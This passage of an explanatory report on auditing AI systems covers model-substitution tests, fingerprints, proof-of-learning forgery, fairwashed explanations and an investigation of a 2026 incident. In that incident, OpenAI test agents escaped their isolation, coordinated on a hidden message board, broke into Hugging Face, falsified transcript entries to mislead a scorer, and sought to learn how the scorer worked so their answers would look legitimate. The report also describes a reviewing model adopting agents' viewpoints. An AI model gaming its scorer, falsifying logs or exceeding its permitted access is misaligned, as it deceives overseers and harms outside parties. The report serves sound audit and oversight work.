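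LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. It also apologised, changed its submission policy and scored the released version, according to the newsletter AiNews. The released version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

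Meta said that it was experimenting with different versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. It also reports that Meta had submitted the model under a name ending in "Experimental", but that readers there were not told the results didn't apply to the free download. According to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

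Meta therefore disclosed that the two versions differed, but not by how much. Both had the same product name, so an audit report needs to identify a model by more than its name. LMArena could find out how much they differed by testing the released version, because Meta had published it. If Meta had kept the weights private, outsiders might have had no second version to compare.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

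The lender's classifier gives the same application the same decision every time, so a single conflicting decision shows that something differs. But language models choose words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can give different replies to the same question. An auditor therefore has to compare many replies from each source.

Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing. P is the distribution of replies from a reference, such as the published weights, and Q is the distribution from the interface under test. The null hypothesis is that P = Q for the chosen prompts, and the alternative is that P ≠ Q. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures whether replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do:

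MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the reference gives the replies "loans need collateral" and "loans need guarantors", and the interface gives "loans require collateral" and "lenders require collateral". The two replies from each source match in two positions. The four comparisons across sources match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sources used the same model, the MMD would be zero on average.

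To judge whether 2 is surprising, the auditor can shuffle the replies into two new groups and recalculate. Four replies can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two splits both give −1. A result as high as 2 would occur by chance one time in three, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

Gao and colleagues collected 250 replies from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. They set the test to wrongly flag an interface serving the stated model 5 per cent of the time. At this setting, the test's median chance of detecting compressed or watermarked versions was 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When they compared replies as plain characters, which is harder, the test always distinguished models from different families, but distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor Llama 3.1 8B only 76 per cent of the time.

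They then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as normal and flagged an interface only if it differed from both, which 11 did. If all 31 had matched one of the two, the 1 per cent error rate they set would have produced less than one false alarm on average. Each test on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose interfaces all passed. The paper declares this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

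### Newer tests and honest variation

Cai and colleagues found the same test less effective on 8-bit versions of the smaller models they tried, which it detected less than 20 per cent of the time. Simpler methods did worse. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style identified compressed versions about as well as chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at best its family and developer, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

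Ordinary questions make that harder. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from real users, sending each one once to the interface and 100 times to a local copy of the claimed model. It then ranked the interface's reply among the local ones by how predictable its words were. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, and a cluster anywhere suggests a difference.

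Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the chance of detection over that range. The average was 86 to 90 per cent for hidden prompts that made a model answer harmful requests, and 39 to 64 per cent for 4-bit versions. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it was about 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also found that the MMD test flagged one service every time because of a harmless difference, a missing space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service 21 per cent of the time.

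Honest providers also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, or penalties for repeating words. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a service as honest if any of a range of legitimate settings could have produced its replies. The method scores how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for changes that affect every reply alike, and counts the replies that still look very unlikely. It sets the limit on that count by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. For short replies from one model, it flags a service if more than seven of 200 replies are too unlikely.

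The researchers classed 26 services as honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short test of whether each service followed the requested temperature. The false-alarm rate on these services never exceeded 6.9 per cent. If one of them had secretly substituted models, though, the researchers would have counted its passes as correct. When they left out the penalty settings, the method flagged the model developer's own service 27 per cent of the time.

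The table shows the chance of detecting a substitute model from short replies when a service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but instead ran the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, or another company's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Share of replies from the substitute | Previous release, 100 requests | Previous release, 200 | Previous release, 400 | Other company, 100 requests | Other company, 200 | Other company, 400 |
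|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With longer replies and default settings, the method had at most a 7 per cent chance of detecting the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies from the substitute. On short replies, versions of the Gao and Zhu tests adjusted to accept the same range of honest settings never detected the main substitutes when they supplied 10 per cent of the replies to 200 requests. Tolerating more honest variation thus makes it easier for a dishonest provider to substitute a model undetected.

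*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs, similar to the one for verification queries:

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (r × q)

Here r is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its replies reveals the substitution, and δ is the chance that the auditor misses it. If the provider reroutes 10 per cent of requests and half of the substitute's replies reveal the substitution, 60 requests give a 95 per cent chance of detection. If only one in 50 of its replies does, the auditor needs about 1,500 requests. When the substitute is a compressed version of the model, q depends heavily on the model and the question.

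### Comparing the audit interface with what users see

Zhu's and Mei's tests need a copy of the claimed model's weights, but the MMD test can compare outputs from any two sources. An auditor without the weights can therefore use it to compare the audit interface with the public product.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* examines this comparison. The 70 per cent detection rate in its simulation is for a company that reversed about 32 per cent of women's refusals on the audit interface, the share needed to pass the four-fifths rule. A company that only narrowly fails the rule would need fewer reversals and would be harder to catch. The auditor also has to divide a fixed number of questions between measuring fairness and checking for manipulation.

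The second channel helps only if the company can't recognise the auditor there. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* suggests changing network addresses and imitating ordinary users' behaviour. If the two channels should show identical data, such as the same social media post, but don't, the auditor can't rely on the audit interface until the company explains the mismatch. The paper treats any such mismatch as proof of manipulation, which goes too far, because some of the gaps in TikTok's research interface were apparently software faults.

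The comparison reveals nothing if the company gives everyone the fairer model during the audit and switches back afterwards.

### Checks on the weights

If the lender commits to its weight file with a hash, the auditor can tell whether the file has changed since the audit, but not whether the lender runs that file. The hash also doesn't cover the approval cut-off, system prompts or filters unless the lender commits to those too. Even harmless compression changes the hash completely.

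The auditor can check whether the committed file is in use by running it on real applications and comparing the results with the letters customers received. If 300 randomly chosen letters all match, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the file would have decided at least 99 per cent of applications the same way. Trusted execution environments aim to provide more direct evidence by attesting which code a processor ran.

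A fingerprint identifies a model by its own characteristics instead of by its exact file. *AdaptPrint* (2026) divides fingerprints into white-box and black-box kinds and contrasts both with watermarks, which a developer adds deliberately.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, build a white-box fingerprint from the way a model's internal representations change between layers. The fingerprint still identifies a model after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model, which helps a developer prove that someone copied its model. But an auditor needs to detect such changes. If the lender fine-tuned its model after the audit and made it less fair, the fingerprint would still match, so a match would show which model the lender started from but not whether the audit result still applies. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026)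 adds that most fingerprints based on internal activations need white-box access and may struggle to separate closely related models.

Zhang and colleagues used a black-box fingerprint to test 24 interfaces from three resellers, and 11 failed. In a controlled trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while the MMD test missed 19 per cent. But a match did not guarantee the same performance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 per cent for the official service. Research cited by Mei and colleagues suggests that a dishonest provider may also be able to imitate a fingerprint.

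An auditor can also sign up as an ordinary customer and run unannounced tests. These tests use the service that customers use, but they cover only the questions, places and times that the auditor tries. If the lender's chatbot sent only Spanish messages to a weaker model, an auditor who wrote only in English would not find out, however many accounts they used. The company may also recognise a tester from payment details or familiar test questions.

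### How long a result stays valid

Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their checks in one period doesn't show that a service will stay the same. An auditor can keep a result useful for longer by recording a baseline on the day of the audit and repeating a low-effort comparison against it afterwards.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and compare the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens with those from earlier requests. They report that this can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. It works only if the service returns those probabilities, and in March 2025 four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not return them.

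Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has a 97 per cent chance of flagging an unchanged model at least once in a year, so the auditor should confirm an alarm with a second test. Even a real change may not matter, since one step of fine-tuning might leave every loan decision the same. The auditor would have to repeat the fairness test to find out.

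An audit report can state that its result expires on a fixed date, or earlier if the company changes the weights, prompts, filters or cut-off. Auditors can then monitor whether the company reports those changes, and their checks work best on unpredictable days. If a lender used a different model on one day in ten, and each check could recognise it, ten checks on random days would catch the lender about 65 per cent of the time, and 30 checks about 96 per cent.

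## Supplied code, training histories and explanations

An auditor who runs a supplied model on chosen applications can see what the model decides, but not how the lender built it or why it rejects an applicant. For that, the lender hands over source code, a training record, and explanations of the model's decisions, each of which can be genuine and still mislead.

### Reading the code

Suppose the lender's program approves every applicant whose score reaches the cut-off. The score depends on a file of weights, and the cut-off comes from a settings file. If the settings file gives one postcode a higher cut-off, an auditor who reads only the code won't find out. The supplied code may also differ from the program that runs, because the lender sent last year's version or a programmer patched the live program without updating the copy on file.

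Some code is misleading even when the auditor has the right version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how a verifier could check declared AI development, describes a training program that overwrites the model's weights with values the company prepared earlier and stored in the "data", without doing any training. A reviewer would have to examine the code and the data together to notice this. Automated review doesn't solve the problem, since Chou and colleagues cite studies in which language models frequently missed sabotaged machine-learning work.

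The auditor can check that the source code matches the running program by compiling the code independently and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the program on the lender's server. The lender has to record its compiler version and build settings, because a different version or different settings can produce a different file from the same code. The auditor also has to copy the program directly from the server, since otherwise the lender chooses which program to send.

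The auditor can then run the program on chosen inputs, which is much more efficient after reading the code and settings. If one of 900 postcodes has a higher cut-off and all have equal numbers of applicants, a random audit set of 400 applications has a 64 per cent chance of including nobody from that postcode. An auditor who has seen the settings can instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode.

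The last check is to rerun past applications with the settings that applied on each date and compare the results with production records, the lender's stored decisions about real customers. A mismatch may come from a hidden setting or just from a loan officer who overrode the program, so the lender has to explain each one. Because the lender also keeps these records, the auditor should compare some of them with the letters customers received.

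### Choosing among equally good models

Code that passes all these checks can still belong to a model that the lender chose because it does well in audits. Chou and colleagues call choosing a model this way soft manipulation, and they distinguish it from hard manipulation, in which a company edits the parameters of a trained model. They call both adversarial multiplicity.

The analysis covers what an auditor would catch at four levels of disclosure. Documents and outputs expose neither hard nor soft manipulation, because a company can describe both in vague but true terms, and adding black-box testing doesn't help. Adding the training data and code exposes hard manipulation, and adding a search plan registered in advance exposes soft manipulation as well. The analysis assumes that companies avoid outright lies for fear of penalties. A company willing to lie could supply false code, so the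 third level also depends on the checks described above.

Refitting, which means training the model again from the disclosed code and data, can't reveal that the lender chose the model from several it trained, because the lender did train the chosen model with that code and data. Suppose the lender's near-equal models have gaps on the audit set that average 0.11 and typically vary by 0.01, so that about 16 per cent of them meet the 0.10 tolerance. If the gaps vary independently, a lender that trains ten models has an 82 per cent chance of finding one that passes, and a lender that trains 20 has a 97 per cent chance.

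Choosing the fairest of several equally accurate models isn't wrong in itself, and customers benefit if the gap is really smaller. But if the lender knew the audit set, part of the improvement may be due to chance in those 400 applications. The auditor can check by testing the model on applications the lender didn't have when it chose.

Chou and colleagues measured how much selecting among similarly accurate models can change decisions about individuals. For each of four public datasets, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models and kept those whose prediction error was within 1 per cent of that of a reference model, which they chose as an honest analyst might. They then counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. They repeated the count with four more requirements, including one on the ratio between groups' rates of favourable decisions.

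| Dataset | People | Decisions that selection could reverse | With four more requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Census income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Hard manipulation could reverse the decision on any one person in the census data, with a single exception, while keeping the error within 1 per cent. One changed prediction barely affects an error averaged over thousands of people. In the German data, where the scored set had 200 people, hard manipulation could push only 30 per cent of predictions to an extreme value without raising the error too far. In the two largest datasets, it could do so for 99.9 per cent.

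An accuracy requirement restricts a model's predictions least where nobody can observe the outcome. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to climate change, which requires predictions for a pre-industrial climate. Their reference model attributed 32 per cent of the risk to climate change. By choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy, they could move the estimate to anywhere between −11 and 48 per cent, or between 1 and 32 per cent if the models also had to meet the extra requirements. Similarly, nobody knows whether the lender's refused applicants would have repaid, so two models that predict equally well for accepted borrowers may refuse very different people.

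The obvious remedy is to make companies disclose how they searched for a model. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found that all the settings they covered require some documentation, but none requires companies to register a search plan. They recommend registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, and compare it with drug trials, where researchers register their statistical methods. Companies would have to register the plan before searching, or they could explore privately and then register a plan that leads to the model they want.

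Registration suits lenders less well, because they update their models often. Chou and colleagues suggest that such companies keep dated versions of their models, so that an applicant can dispute a decision using the version that made it. They also tested Reconcile, an algorithm that uses observed outcomes to settle disagreements between two models. It resolved most disagreements, but when they had chosen the second model to reverse a particular decision, the reversal survived two to seven times as often as when they drew the second model at random.

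### Checking a training history

Refitting a model exposes edited parameters only if the result is close enough to the original to compare, and for neural networks it usually isn't. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that hardware introduces small variations, so no two training runs end with exactly the same weights.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes checking the training in short stretches. The company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, and records which data it used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Differences between the original and repeated training stay small over a short stretch, so the auditor accepts the stretch if the two sets of weights differ by less than a set tolerance.

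Researchers soon showed that a false training history could pass verification. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, altered training data so that it appeared to lead to a model they already had, using much less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with loose verification settings, which the auditor controls, but they also identified two broader weaknesses.

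A fixed tolerance is one weakness of checking a training history by repeating its steps. If every step in a false history is smaller than the tolerance, every step passes, even when the auditor checks them all. Dividing the mismatch between the recorded and repeated weights by the distance the weights moved, as Choi and colleagues do, partly fixes this. Suppose a recorded step moves the weights by 0.005, but repeating it moves them by only 0.001 in the same direction. The mismatch of 0.004 is within a fixed tolerance of 0.01, but it is four times the distance the weights moved when the auditor repeated the step.

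The other weakness is the choice of steps. To save time, the original method rechecks only the largest steps in each pass through the data, so a forger can make those genuine and invent the rest. An auditor can avoid this by choosing stretches at random after the company has committed to its checkpoints. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate the chance of catching a history in which a share s is invented, when the auditor rechecks k stretches:

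P(detection) ≥ 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10 per cent of a training history is invented, rechecking 29 stretches of it gives a 95 per cent chance of detection, however long the training took. Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on networks of up to about 500,000 parameters, rechecking ten stretches in each run. Between 31 and 49 per cent of runs passed when 10 per cent of the record was invented, depending on the type of network, and none passed when half was. Statistical detectors that examined only the figures the trainer reported, such as the size of each update, did little better than chance.

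The formula assumes that nobody can predict the draw before committing to the whole run. If the auditor reveals the stretches one at a time, a forger can safely invent the rest after seeing the last one. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that their protocol doesn't yet check that the recorded stretches join up and end in the submitted model. For the lender, the auditor should always recheck the final stretch and compare its end with the supplied model, because this would reveal an edit to the finished model.

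Rechecking takes a lot of computation when checkpoints are far apart. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. If the records for two of the 18 stretches between checkpoints were false, an auditor would have to repeat 14 stretches for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

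They therefore looked for cheaper evidence, and found it in how models memorise. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the company reported truthfully, M usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the company invented the checkpoint, this jump is missing.

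The jumps also give a rough upper limit on how much of the reported data the company skipped. By definition, 10 per cent of unseen passages have jumps in the bottom tenth for unseen text. If 2 per cent of the passages in a reported stretch have jumps in that range, the company skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent of that stretch. When the auditor samples 1 per cent of the data, these tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

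Choi and colleagues also want to stop companies from tailoring data to a model they already have. In their scheme, the starting weights and the order of the data follow from a hash of the dataset, so changing one character of the data changes both. The company also adds a random number of its choice to the hash, so that it can repeat experiments. A lender could try many numbers and keep the model that does best in the audit, so even a perfect proof of training doesn't rule out soft manipulation.

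Undisclosed data is harder to find, because the auditor has no passages to test for memorisation. Repeating a stretch of training did expose code that the researchers had secretly added, equal to 5 per cent of that stretch's data. But a modest addition to a few stretches would probably go unnoticed, so the method can't detect copyright violations or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The defence that uses the hash also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance.

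The auditor needs suitable hardware as well as the training data and weights, which many companies will refuse to share. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the disclosure, but they take far more computation. A simpler option is to train on a platform that keeps its own records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs training jobs and signs hashes of the files involved, so that an auditor can check the company's files against them. The records are independent evidence only if someone other than the company runs the platform, and they don't show whether the company trained another model elsewhere.

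These methods aren't ready for routine audits of large models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for research into proofs of learning that resist attack, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the approach as needing research and development. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can prove such a method secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test their check against forgers who adapt to it. Their procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the auditor trains a comparison model. That may be practical for the lender's classifier, but not for a large language model.

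### Explanations that flatter the model

Even a complete training history wouldn't show an applicant why the model rejected her, so companies offer explanations. One common kind is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that imitates the complex one. A company that supplies one is claiming that the complex model decides in roughly the same way. The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree.

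An explanation can closely match a model's decisions and still make the model look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained an unfair model on US census data about income, then searched for short rule lists that imitated it but treated men and women more equally. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of cases, but its gap between men and women was 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model. For a model trained on Florida criminal records, the best list agreed on 74.8 per cent of cases and had a gap between racial groups of 0.080, compared with 0.17 for the model.

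The lender's 400 applications show why this is possible. Its model approves 120 of 200 men and 98 of 200 women. Suppose the lender's explanation copies every decision except that it also approves 22 of the women whom the model declined. It agrees with the model on 94.5 per cent of cases and shows no gap at all. An honest explanation might have the same fidelity, but its 22 errors would be spread across both groups:

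| | Flattering explanation | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Men: model declined, explanation approves | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Men: model approved, explanation declines | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Women: model declined, explanation approves | 22 of 102 | 6 of 102 |
| Women: model approved, explanation declines | 0 of 98 | 5 of 98 |
| Agreement with the model | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Gap between men and women | 0 | 0.10 |

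The honest explanation also understates the true gap of 0.11, by enough to meet the 0.10 tolerance. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) prove that an imperfect explanation understates the model's gap whenever it makes errors at the same rates in both groups, because the errors blur the difference between them. An understated gap therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, and an auditor should measure fairness on the model's own decisions, never on an explanation of them.

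Shamsabadi and colleagues' test for fairwashing, FRAUD-Detect, builds a table like the one above for each group and measures how much the two groups' error rates differ. In the example, the flattering explanation wrongly approves 22 per cent of the women whom the model declined and none of the men, while the honest one wrongly approves about 6 per cent of each. In experiments on three datasets, error rates differed between groups much more for fairwashed explanations than for honest ones. Companies that knew about the test could evade it only by accepting gaps of more than ten percentage points.

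FRAUD-Detect needs the model's real decisions, which customers who complain can supply from their decision letters. If the lender supplies both the decisions and the explanation, it can make them agree.

Checking the explanation on new people may not be enough. In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was only slightly lower for people outside the group that the explanation was built for. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues showed in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that fairwashed explanations can carry over to new people and even to other models. They suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all explanations with high fidelity. For the lender, explanations that agree with the model on 94.5 per cent of cases could show any gap from 0 to 0.22, so the gap in the one it picked is almost useless as evidence.

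Explanations of single decisions leave a company even more freedom. The 2019 experiments covered 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected while favouring men among similar people. For each woman, the researchers found a rule list that also rejected her but treated the men and women similar to her equally. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank can truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have received the loan with double the income, without mentioning that she would also have received it if she belonged to the favoured group.

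Standard explanation tools can miss the real reason for a model's decision. The widely used methods LIME and SHAP change an applicant's details many times and record how the model's output changes. Some of these changes create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that both methods can miss a model's bias if the model recognises such inputs and gives unbiased results for them, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test cycle. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to make these methods resist the attack.

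An auditor can avoid unrealistic inputs by testing the explanation on plausible applications. If the lender tells a woman that she would have been approved with double the income, the auditor resubmits her application with that income, and then with only her sex changed. If doubling her income doesn't bring approval, the explanation is false. If each change brings approval on its own, the explanation is true but leaves out a reason that she could have challenged. Changing only the recorded sex can miss discrimination through related details, such as part-time work, so the auditor should also compare her with real men whose finances are similar.

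## Logs, records and staff statements: lessons from the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

An auditor can resubmit a loan application to see how a system handles it today, but needs logs, which are records that software writes as it works, and the recollections of staff to find out what the system and its operators did in the past. The company usually holds the logs and employs the staff.

A detailed investigation based on logs, records and staff statements followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools). Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without open internet access, but many got online, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a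 company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the agents had done.

### The terms of the investigation

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

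| Subject | Terms | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set | Agents' secret message boards in May; their intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Questions | Seven: the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were adequate |
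| Payment | None, though OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 | |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the outline of the terms | Some quantities, details of the main model's training, and all but 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning |
| Access | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI collected, and conversations with nine of its researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; use of the main model |

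An unreleased model ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so the investigators couldn't rerun it on the same tasks and had to work from the records.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

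### Finding out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of what each agent wrote and did, and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't tell from this selection how many other agents had taken part.

The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by tracing events to records, as the researchers testing TikTok's interface did. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant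 activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 99 to the agent responsible and 93 to the exact action. With one miss in 100, up to about 5 per cent of messages could still have come from agents outside the collection. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board. The rest is missing because some transcripts end early or lost a section when an agent's computing environment reset.

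This check starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found some communication outside the board, which they believe was a small minority. Both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. Comparing them, like Giglietto's comparison of two Facebook sources, works well for catching mistakes, but a company set on deceiving an auditor could make its sources agree.

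The investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI told METR that it had switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that when it took the old server offline on 5 July, it "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old one's contents. A reader of both reports would ask for those contents, but METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

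### Records that the agents falsified

The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and were trying to mislead it, not people.

The investigators learned of the falsified entries only on their third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the later one missed at least one known case, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. It can't rule out subtler falsification. It argues that if agents had moved from crude tests to successful concealment, the searches should have found some cases in between, and they found none. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the searches being able to recognise such cases.

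In the earlier examples, the company was the possible source of false evidence. Here, even if OpenAI passed on its records exactly as it found them, as it attested, some would still have been false. So even an auditor who trusts a company needs to check how its logs were made and what could write to them.

Where a log was kept affected how far METR could rely on it. Agents often edited log files that they could reach, but OpenAI produced the transcripts by a separate mechanism, so those edits didn't affect METR's evidence. The messages on the board were less protected, because agents had gained administrator rights over its server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in a way that matters, partly because it saw no successful deletion, but it can't rule that out.

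### An OpenAI model read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each would take 65,000 hours, and the investigators had six days on site.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators had time to check. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent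 had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

METR says its method was not robust to the possibility that the model lied. METR noticed no specific lies, but is not confident that it would have noticed them.

Auditors could reduce this risk by testing the model the way they test companies. Before the model reads the transcripts, the auditor adds altered copies of some of them, each containing a known event planted by a person, and then counts how many of the planted events the model reports. If it reports 40 of 50, it misses roughly one in five events of that kind, though real events may be harder to spot than planted ones. Using a second model from a different developer would also help, since it is less likely to miss the same events. OpenAI might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but an auditor could run a model with public weights on OpenAI's premises.

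### What the companies' own reports added

The strongest evidence of who attacked Hugging Face came from matching two companies' records. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says that an alert on 19 July led it to files its agents had stored with an outside service, and that on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. The credentials are long and hard to guess, so two investigations are very unlikely to find the same ones by coincidence.

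Hugging Face's records also support the closing date OpenAI set for METR's investigation. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read show agents losing access at that time.

METR and OpenAI give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material for their exercises, including solutions. METR found that, within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. A company relying on OpenAI's account might try to prevent a repeat by hiding the solutions better, but that would do little to stop agents that wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

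OpenAI's report covers events that METR's terms excluded. It says that an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, and that on 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to be stopped. These admissions are credible because they reflect badly on the company. But they come only from OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed other warnings. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

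Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. She found it noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included code and evidence from its own systems.

Small discrepancies are also worth following up. OpenAI says one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR says the agent found two that worked. The reports may be counting different things, and the original log entry would show whether they are. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI drew on METR's findings and both relied on the same transcripts.

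### Whether the investigation was independent

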